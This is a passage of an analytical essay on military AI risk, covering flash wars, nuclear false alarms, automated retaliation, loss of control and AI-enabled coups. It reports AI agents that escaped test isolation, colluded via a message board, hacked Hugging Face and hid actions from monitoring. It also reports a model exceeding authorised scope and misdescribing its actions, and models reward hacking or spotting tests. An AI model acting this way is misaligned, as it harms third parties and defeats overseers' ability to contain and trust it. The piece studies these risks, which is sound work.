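Others dispute that account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Independent researchers point to a combination of causes. Scharre concludes only that automated trading made the fall worse, a point on which these accounts agree. The trader's case is also worrying because someone who learns how a rival's program reacts can provoke it on purpose. A third party that wanted two states to fight could try the same thing.

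The analogy fails in some ways that make war more dangerous than trading. Regulators responded to the crash with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants armed forces to learn from these safeguards. But an exchange can halt everyone at once, while an army can halt only its own weapons, and an enemy who knew what triggered the pause could trigger it and then attack. An army can still limit its own weapons, for example by making them stop after an hour without a fresh order. But it can't undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

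In other ways, automated fighting is easier to contain than automated trading. A trading program has permission to trade all day, while a government can withhold permission to fire from most of its weapons in peacetime. Drones run out of fuel and ammunition. Turning a skirmish between patrols into a war takes further decisions, most of which people would make over hours or days. A flash war that runs from the first shot to the last without human decisions seems unlikely outside cyberspace. It is easier to imagine a five-minute clash that leaves two governments with sunken ships, dead sailors and strong domestic pressure to respond.

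CNAS also describes how a single error could spread. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time, but copies of the same software could. If a fleet of autonomous weapons misread a new kind of civilian transponder as a missile seeker, every weapon in range might fire at around the same time, and the other side would have good reason to think the attack was coordinated.

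### Acts that nobody can interpret

Governments infer an opponent's intentions from what its forces do. If a destroyer shoots down an aircraft, the other side assumes that its captain gave the order and asks whether the captain was following instructions from the capital. If an uncrewed ship does it, the other side can't tell from the wreckage whether leaders ordered the attack or gave a general permission that covered a case they never imagined, or whether the software failed or an outsider took control of it.

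An apology would help only a little, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it a malfunction. CNAS notes the same problem with the hotline between Washington and Moscow, where a denial proves nothing because a side that had launched its missiles would also deny it. The ship's electronic logs might establish whether the attack was a malfunction, but the owner would have to show military software to an adversary, who would have to believe that nobody had altered it.

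Restraint is also harder to convey to an AI system than to people. Scharre observes that commanders can give people ambiguous guidance, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to make sense of it. He suspects that more machine autonomy would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 more brittle. Even if a frontier model accepted such guidance, neither side could be confident how the model would apply it. Language models have escalated in some simulated crises.

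Ambiguity can also help leaders avoid a war. Two governments that don't want to fight may both call a lost aircraft an accident, whatever they privately believe. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives the example of Russia, which used proxy forces in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 to pursue its aims below the threshold of direct conflict with NATO. The paper argues that tension with NATO rose when Russia abandoned this approach and invaded openly. Uncertainty about who ordered an attack is therefore most dangerous when leaders already expect the worst, or when they have too little time to agree on a harmless explanation.

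### Cheaper fights

Fear of casualties is one reason governments stay out of wars. If machines take the risks, leaders may send them to places where they would not send soldiers. People who expect unmanned forces to be stabilising accept this but argue that losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a soldier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Larger losses are bearable too. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. But Ukraine was already at war, so its losses are weak evidence of how a government at peace would react.

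More fights, each less likely to grow, could mean either more or less danger overall. Kempkey and colleagues give a formula for the risk that smaller wars lead to a war between great powers, which in simplified notation is:

*Risk = N × I × E × (1 − D)*

*N* is the rate at which smaller wars occur, *I* the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, *E* the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and *D* the chance that they defuse it. If cheap drones made involvement 50% more likely but escalation one third less likely, the risk would not change, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. Kempkey and colleagues think AI will probably increase the risk, but concede that the increase may be small.

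The best evidence against those who warn that AI could widen a war is the Cold War, when the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of wars but never went to war with each other. They reply that the pressure to escalate was high and that leaders managed it, sometimes only just. In their account, success depended on practised channels of communication, hours to decide, patrons who could keep some distance from their proxies, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. Of these conditions, AI most directly threatens the time leaders have to decide and the distance between patrons and proxies.

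A record of zero escalations is also only weak evidence that the risk was low. If 36 such wars had each had an independent 8% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would have been a 5% chance that none did. The record rules out a very high risk per war, but it doesn't show that the risk was negligible.

Alliances could turn a small incident into a large one. Kempkey and colleagues describe Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. That pressure could trigger the Philippines' mutual defence treaty with the United States. If an autonomous Chinese vessel sank a Philippine supply boat there, the United States would have to decide whether to fight over an attack that perhaps nobody in Beijing had chosen to make.

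### Fear for the nuclear deterrent

A nuclear deterrent works only if enough of it would survive an enemy's first strike to hit back. Countries therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines and on trucks. If AI could combine satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals well enough to find the hidden weapons, an attacker might hope to destroy them all at once.

Scharre thinks this is very unlikely, because the attacker would have to locate nearly every weapon in real time and shoot down whatever it missed. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, that chance is only about 37%. These figures assume that whether one launcher survives is independent of whether the others do, so they may understate the attacker's chance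 of destroying them all. A program that learned to recognise one type of launcher under its camouflage could find many of the others the same way.

The more realistic danger is that the defender *believes* its weapons have become vulnerable. It might build more of them, as Scharre thinks China is doing partly in response to American drones and satellites. In a crisis, it might plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, or allow junior commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. These responses make sense to a frightened government even if its rival has no plan to strike, and they all make an accidental war more likely.

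Scharre calls tracking mobile launchers with image recognition a great potential use of AI in nuclear operations. It could reassure the country doing the tracking, but the owner of the launchers cannot know whether the other side wants their locations for early warning or for targeting. This uncertainty complicates the case for using AI only to improve warning.

### Why most alarms would still be false

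Better detection is the most plausible way AI could make nuclear war less likely. People easily overlook that its benefit depends on how rare real attacks are.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. What is the chance that an alarm is real?

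Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. So 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real, which is about 1%. In symbols, where *p* is the daily chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

*P(attack | alarm) = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]*

If AI cut false alarms a hundredfold, there would be 100 of them alongside the 99 real ones, so an alarm would still be real only about half the time. The table gives the results under other assumptions.

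| Assumptions | Chance that the alarm is real |
| --- | --- |
| Original system | About 1% |
| False alarms a hundred times rarer | About 50% |
| Original system, plus an independent second sensor that is equally accurate and agrees | About 99% |
| Original system, plus a second program that agrees but repeats half of the false alarms | About 2% |
| Original system in a crisis, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack that day | About 91% |
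| The same crisis, with false alarms a hundred times more common | About 9% |

The hundredfold improvement is still worth having, because it removes 99 of every 100 chances for someone to launch by mistake. But each remaining alarm is as likely to be false as real, and officers who had never seen the system fail would probably trust it far more than those odds justify.

A second source of evidence helps much more, provided it fails for different reasons. The United States already requires this for missile warning, using satellites to detect a missile's heat and then radars to track it. Real warning systems also produce far more alarms than the illustration assumes. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of nearly three moderately serious alarms a week in the United States from 1977 to 1984, and staff had to rule each one out.

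The crisis rows may matter most. An alarm is more credible when an attack is more likely, but a crisis also brings enemy exercises, jamming and damaged sensors, which cause false alarms. No one has good data on the likelihood of an attack or the rate of false alarms in a crisis, so no one could tell whether a real system was in the 91% case or the 9% case.

### Better warning

Even critics of automated launch see a large role for AI in intelligence. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, thinks that software able to connect intelligence reports quickly would be invaluable in a crisis. His example is the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba shortly before the 1962 missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the photographs until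 January 1963. By then, American commanders had planned a bombing campaign and an invasion without knowing that warheads were probably on the island.

Scharre is more cautious about software that estimates the probability of an attack. Engineers have no examples of a modern surprise nuclear attack to train it on, and no way to check whether an output of "70%" is right. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried a similar system called VRYAN, which looked for signs of American war preparations such as growing stocks of donated blood. KGB officers had an incentive to send reports, so they sent bogus ones. The Arms Control Association also warns that AI in nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

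Scharre suggests a narrower use that seems more promising. Officers would use a model only to list possible causes of a false alarm for staff to check, such as a training tape left in the computer or a scientific rocket. If the model is wrong, staff lose a little time checking. That delay is acceptable as long as the country's weapons can survive an attack, but a government that believes it must launch within six minutes may not have time to check.

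### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

Some strategists argue that automatic retaliation prevents war because an attacker cannot hope that a frightened leader will hesitate. The economist Thomas Schelling called a device that is certain to respond a "little black box". According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, he reasoned that the more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains from testing the other side's resolve.

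The Soviet Union built the nearest real example. It is called Perimeter, and Western writers often call it the "dead hand". Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends part of the missile unlock codes to a special radio station, which switches the system on.
2. Equipment at the station monitors its link to the general staff and watches for nuclear explosions nearby.
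3. If the link breaks and the equipment detects explosions, it composes a launch order and transmits it to rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets carry radios in place of warheads. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit the order, and the missiles launch without their local crews.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviets tested the whole sequence, and an SS-18 missile flew from its silo in Kazakhstan towards a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

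Accounts differ on how much of the launch decision Perimeter leaves to people. Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while machines do the rest. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker, possibly a junior officer of 25, who chooses whether to press the button. If that is right, Perimeter delegates the decision more than it automates it. Blair says the United States did something comparable from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, by authorising some commanders to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders after nuclear explosions on American soil.

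Perimeter fits Schelling's theory badly, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and a device can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it. Two people involved with the system told *Wired*, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that its purpose was instead to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was guaranteed could wait out an uncertain alarm rather than launch at once. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to any force that could survive a first strike.

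In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American system in which AI would detect an attack, choose among responses that the president had approved in advance, and direct the launch. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would soon leave a president too little time to respond. They also considered a force better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack, and weapons that would put rivals under equal time pressure, but they saw drawbacks in all three.

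*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* refined the idea five years later. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of that choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would have to produce the same result for each assessment, and a person would step in if their results differed.

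O'Brien disputes the premise. A hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so it gives more warning, even if its target is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are hard to detect, but they already threatened Washington during the Cold War. Some American missile submarines are also always at sea, whatever happens to the capital. He would rather spend money on mobile command posts, or on restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, than on automation. He also expects an adversary to feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it begins, which would leave the software with inputs quite unlike its training data. By contrast, software playing Go, the game Lowther and McGiffin mention, always has complete and accurate information about the board.

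The American proposal is also more vulnerable to false alarms than Perimeter. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and a broken link to the leadership, and a false alarm is very unlikely to produce both. In automatic mode, the American system could respond to weapons it had detected in flight, which is where the false-alarm problem is worst. Requiring several algorithms to agree would help only if they used different sensors, since programs reading the same corrupted data may all be wrong. An adversary who heard that the system had been switched to automatic might also think the United States was preparing a first strike.

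Automating nuclear retaliation adds little deterrence if submarines already make retaliation nearly certain. It might help deter an enemy who doubted that the president would ever give the order, but that gain seems narrow compared with the large new risk. Experimenters have begun to test how people respond to automated nuclear threats.

### How to tell which theory is right

Both theories hold that AI will speed up detection and planning, but they differ on how armed forces will use the time saved. If AI gives a commander a target list two hours earlier, the optimistic theory predicts two more hours of checking and the pessimistic theory an attack two hours earlier. Armed forces could measure this in exercises by recording when the information arrived, what staff checked, and how often they rejected the software's recommendation. If rejections become rarer as decisions get faster, and tests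 with planted errors show that the software is no more accurate than before, staff are approving recommendations without properly checking them.

Researchers could study unmanned forces by comparing how governments respond to the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft in similar disputes. They would also need to count how often each kind is sent into danger. If states rarely retaliate for the loss of a drone, that would support the optimistic theory only if drones didn't also cause many more incidents. Researchers could also examine brief clashes between automated systems, particularly whether they stopped because an operator stepped in or because the weapons ran out of targets.

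Changes in nuclear policy would show whether better surveillance reassures governments. A government that feels safer might take missiles off high alert, while a frightened one would add launchers, adopt launch on warning or pass authority to lower commanders. China's nuclear build-up looks more like a response to fear, but it could have other causes. The claim that automatic retaliation deters attacks is the hardest to test, because the absence of an attack could mean either that the deterrent worked or that it was never needed.

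## Why control over advanced systems is in doubt

Automated retaliation and flash wars are dangerous even if every machine behaves as its designers intended. A further worry with the most capable models is that nobody can be sure they will behave that way.

Engineers wrote the rules for older air-defence guns, so they could trace a bad shot to a faulty rule, a broken sensor or a situation nobody had foreseen. Instead of writing rules, the developer of a frontier model adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well on training tasks. The developer can then observe what the model does but only partly explain why. Researchers call a model *misaligned* if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI. They don't think that methods for examining a model's inner workings can yet provide conclusive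 evidence that experts would generally accept.

When an agent built on a frontier model can't carry out an instruction, it may look for another way to finish the task, whereas older automation usually stops or reports an error. This makes the agent more useful but harder to contain.

### What it means to lose control

People use "loss of control" for anything from an ignored instruction to Skynet, the fictional defence network in the *Terminator* films. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort these cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and containing it may take great effort and expense. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

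These degrees describe outcomes but don't explain how control fails. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control depends on a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A commander with a group of drones has to know what they are doing, choose a response and get an order to them in time. Jamming can block both the information and the order even when the drones work perfectly. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI far less capable than a superintelligence.

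People can also give up control without any machine resisting them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a distinction between active loss, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. An officer who approves a hundred recommended targets in a shift may already be close to passive loss.

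The Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that armed forces test whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain serious actions outside a system's authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. In its example, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes. The test is useful because an army can run it in an exercise without having to settle whether the machine "meant" to disobey.

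### How control fails, and why war makes it worse

Training rewards what a developer can measure, which is rarely everything the developer wants. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to collect the same targets over and over in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Many measures of military success are also poor, and the real aim, getting the enemy to stop fighting, is achieved too late and has too many causes to serve as a training signal. Suppose developers instead reward a targeting model for each vehicle that later images confirm as destroyed. The model may learn to prefer parked vehicles in the open, including abandoned ones, because their destruction is easy to confirm. Its score would then rise without any reduction in the enemy's usable force.

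A model may also behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Two aims can produce the same behaviour as long as conditions stay the same, so good behaviour in training doesn't show which one the model has learned. For example, a model meant to stop when its operator objects might instead learn to stop when a message arrives on a particular channel, and the difference would appear only when that channel failed. Conditions change often in war, and the data that would prepare a model for those changes is scarce. There are no records, for instance, of a war between great powers that both use AI. Lost communications make the problem worse, because armed forces most want a machine to act autonomously when they can't contact it, and then they can't correct it either.

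A military model faces an enemy with a state's resources and every reason to mislead it, whereas civilian developers mostly worry about accidents and criminals. Armies have long used decoys to fool sensors, but a frontier model also reads documents, intercepted messages and reports from the public, some of which the enemy can write. If the model accepts a false statement as fact or follows a planted instruction, the enemy has influenced the decision without needing access to the weapon.

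Testing is the usual way to catch these problems, but a good test record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and an army that used the system 20,000 times in a month might then see 20 failures. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble wartime conditions, and the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover. Frontier models also sometimes produce reasoning about whether they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in use.

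War also gives governments reasons to accept a system they would reject in peacetime. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that even smaller wars could raise the risk of losing control over advanced AI. Governments short of time might deploy less reliable systems, and exhausted states might let AI replace officials and intelligence staff. The confusion of war could also hide early signs of trouble. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work, and point out that the pressure to deploy depends on how much safety measures reduce speed or capability and on how strongly armed forces prefer predictable systems. An army whose own weapons have misfired may become more cautious.

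### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Until 2026, most evidence for these failures came from small experiments. That July, OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills by launching tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but agents found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

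Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly took part.

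The cause seems to have been reward hacking combined with unsolvable tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but the attack did not improve their scores.

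The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical. OpenAI describes one agent that held back because its instructions did not cover harm to real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

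None of this required hostility towards people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* also warns against reading human motives into the agents, some of which ended their own runs to get information for the other agents. It calls the technical explanation more troubling in some ways, because it means deception can arise without malice.

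OpenAI had switched off many of the protections that its customers' systems have. It later found that the instructions and controls of its public product reduced how often a model compromised infrastructure in the same test, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its existing monitoring did not cover these tests, and would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant.

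OpenAI is the only source for these claims about safeguards. The outside investigators spent six days at the company, looked mostly at a single week, and had no mandate to check OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they say the text notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. Their evidence on what the agents did is much stronger, since they had over a thousand full transcripts. The incident looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

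### GPT-6.1 Astra and staying within scope

A second piece of evidence is OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems finds it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

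Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra varied with the test. OpenAI's safety overview found it better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But in simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it did so after being explicitly told that anything not on a list was out of bounds.

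Both results could be correct. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The model might be more careful with real targets, or other tests might make it look more careful than it is. A defence ministry choosing a model would want to know which is true, but it can't determine that from the published percentages.

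OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that testing before release can work, but in October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

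### What carries over to armed forces

Persistence on impossible tasks is probably the behavior that carries over most directly to military use. A military agent will often get tasks it can't complete, such as finding a missile launcher that left the area yesterday. Its users want it to keep trying despite jamming and missing data, but to stop before exceeding its authority. OpenAI has not yet found a reliable way to get both.

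Agents can also influence one another. The Pentagon's planned network of agents would connect systems that testers may have approved one at a time. If one agent accepts another's message as an order, as happened in July, testers can learn little about the network by testing each agent separately.

Armed forces may also be slower to recognise what has gone wrong. OpenAI had logs, its own engineers and outside experts, and still took weeks to connect the early signs. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address that cause. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A wartime commander would have to decide much sooner whether to keep using the system, and secrecy could keep the best investigators away.

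Other parts of the evidence apply poorly to military systems. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so their conduct is weak evidence about a model that summarises intelligence reports. It is almost no evidence about a small image recogniser on a drone, which can't plan an escape. Frontier models already in military use may also have less freedom to act than those agents had. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven system in Operation Epic Fury. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reporting is more relevant to a system that only advises, because an officer who asks which sources a model checked needs a true answer.

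The closest military parallel is cyber operations. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Such an agent can't have a public product's general refusal to hack, so its safety depends mostly on whether it stays with its authorised targets. OpenAI could notify Hugging Face and apologise, but if a military agent strayed into a hospital network or a nuclear power's early-warning system, the other government might not believe that nobody had ordered it.

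### Would such a system need to be given weapons?

The simplest argument for keeping weapons away from a system that may be misaligned is that the same fault does more damage when the system has more access. A model that exceeds its instructions once in 1,000 uses might misdirect a shipment if it works in a supply office, but it might start a war if it controls a missile battery. Stix and colleagues, who call military use a high-stakes setting, recommend limiting a system's access, and what it may do without asking, to the minimum its task requires. They also expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solve alignment, so the case for limits is stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory about a machine's aims.

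The main objection is that the limits fail in the case that matters most. A system capable enough to threaten humanity would not need anyone to give it weapons, because it could break into military networks or deceive people into acting for it. Stix and colleagues themselves warn about future systems that could gain access on their own or manipulate users into granting it. The July incident makes this less hypothetical, because the agents obtained credentials and computing power that nobody had given them. On this view, a ban on AI in weapons gives up military advantages and protects only against systems that don't pose the main danger.

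Keeping current AI systems away from weapons reduces the harm they can do. The objection is right that this would not be enough against an extremely capable system, but it treats capability as all or nothing. The agents of July 2026 could break into a company, yet they also got in each other's way, left thousands of messages behind and spent days on an attack that could not help them. Current systems are like those agents, capable enough to do serious harm but too clumsy to hide it.

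Barriers also give defenders more time to notice a system that is trying to reach a weapon. If the system must get past four barriers, and defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, they would notice at least one about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If the armed forces had already granted access that removed two barriers, the figure would fall to 51%. These numbers are invented, and treating the chances as independent is optimistic, because a system that gains control of the monitoring software may get past every later barrier unseen. Barriers outside the network hold up better. A system cannot hack a key that two people have to turn by hand, although a false warning might persuade them to turn it.

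Having time to respond to a warning sign helps only if someone acts on it. At OpenAI, nearly two months passed between the first sighting of the message board and the security alert of 19 July that led investigators to the agents. The UK institute responded faster that month. Its agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, and it shut the runs down and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to Eurasia Review. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, using fake identities to win approval, and a human volunteer rejected the code.

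This argument supports some restrictions much better than others. A ban on autonomous drones that run on small recognition models would do little to prevent loss of control, because those models can't seek further access. Keeping frontier models out of targeting and command, or out of the software that can order a nuclear launch, addresses the problem directly. The risk of losing control also weakens the argument from competition, since a government that takes the risk seriously has a reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't. But the evidence so far leaves room for doubt, and governments that doubt the risk will not be persuaded.

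### Forces that cannot refuse an order

A system that obeys perfectly creates a different danger. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to someone, so a ruler can have full control of an army while the public has lost control of the ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this worry. Until now, anyone seizing power illegally has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If loyal machines replaced soldiers, a leader could attempt a coup with very few supporters, even in an established democracy.

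The paper also describes routes that don't start with a head of government. Someone at an AI company could build a *secret loyalty* into a model, so that military robots using it pass every security test and later act for that person. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking. Secret loyalties make weak testing a more serious problem, because someone who knows the tests would have designed the behaviour to pass them.

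Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. Soldiers carry out most coups, and many have fired on crowds when ordered to. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a constitution better than a frightened conscript. But someone has to decide which orders are illegal, and a ruler who controls the machine's training can change that decision. Letting machines refuse orders is also in tension with the fear of misalignment, which makes people want machines that always accept correction. Armed forces want obedience too, and the Pentagon has complained that a supplier's model might refuse lawful tasks.

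Davidson and his co-authors propose dividing control over advanced AI, to avoid choosing between systems that obey and systems that act independently. They want governments to set principles for its use, buy critical systems from several independent suppliers and have experts audit models for secret loyalties. This seems sensible, though using several suppliers offers little protection if one leader commands all their products.

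The danger is still some way off, because present-day forces need many people, even to fly drones. It would grow as that number fell, whether or not the machines ran on frontier models. A treaty on weapons of war might not cover police or internal security forces. Requiring a person to approve each attack would slow an automated force down, but a ruler would need only a few loyal approvers, while an ordinary army needs thousands of people willing to shoot.

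## False alarms and accidents with automated weapons

Most plans for using AI safely in war rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Armed forces have given people this job for decades, with warning computers and air-defence weapons that are simple by today's standards. Inquiries and declassified files show how those people coped, including one case in which the crew made a mistake even though the machine's data were correct.

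### The NORAD warnings of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, collects satellite and radar data and tells other command posts whether missiles are coming. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

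Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls that a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow moved into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

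The next serious alarm had nothing to do with tests. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed it from official papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The papers disagree about some of the times, but the early morning of 3 June 1980 went roughly like this:

- **02:25.** A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, shows two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it shows 200.
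- **02:27.** SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **02:28.** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **02:31.** SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **02:37.** A Pentagon display shows 200 submarine missiles. A little later it shows 220 land-based ones, all of which have supposedly landed already.
- **02:49.** The Pentagon's duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders.
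- **02:51.** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **02:57.** The conference ends.

SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that staff at every command post recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Yet the alert lasted half an hour. The senators explain the threat conference as a way of closing the incident. Podvig thinks this explanation is far too generous, because NORAD had already dismissed the data and the conference itself led to an aircraft taking off.

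A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents caused the false alarm. To check that its lines to the other command posts worked, NORAD constantly sent them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. SAC took 17 minutes to end that alert, 13 of them after the other command posts had finished discussing it.

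NORAD removed the missile count from its routine message and installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

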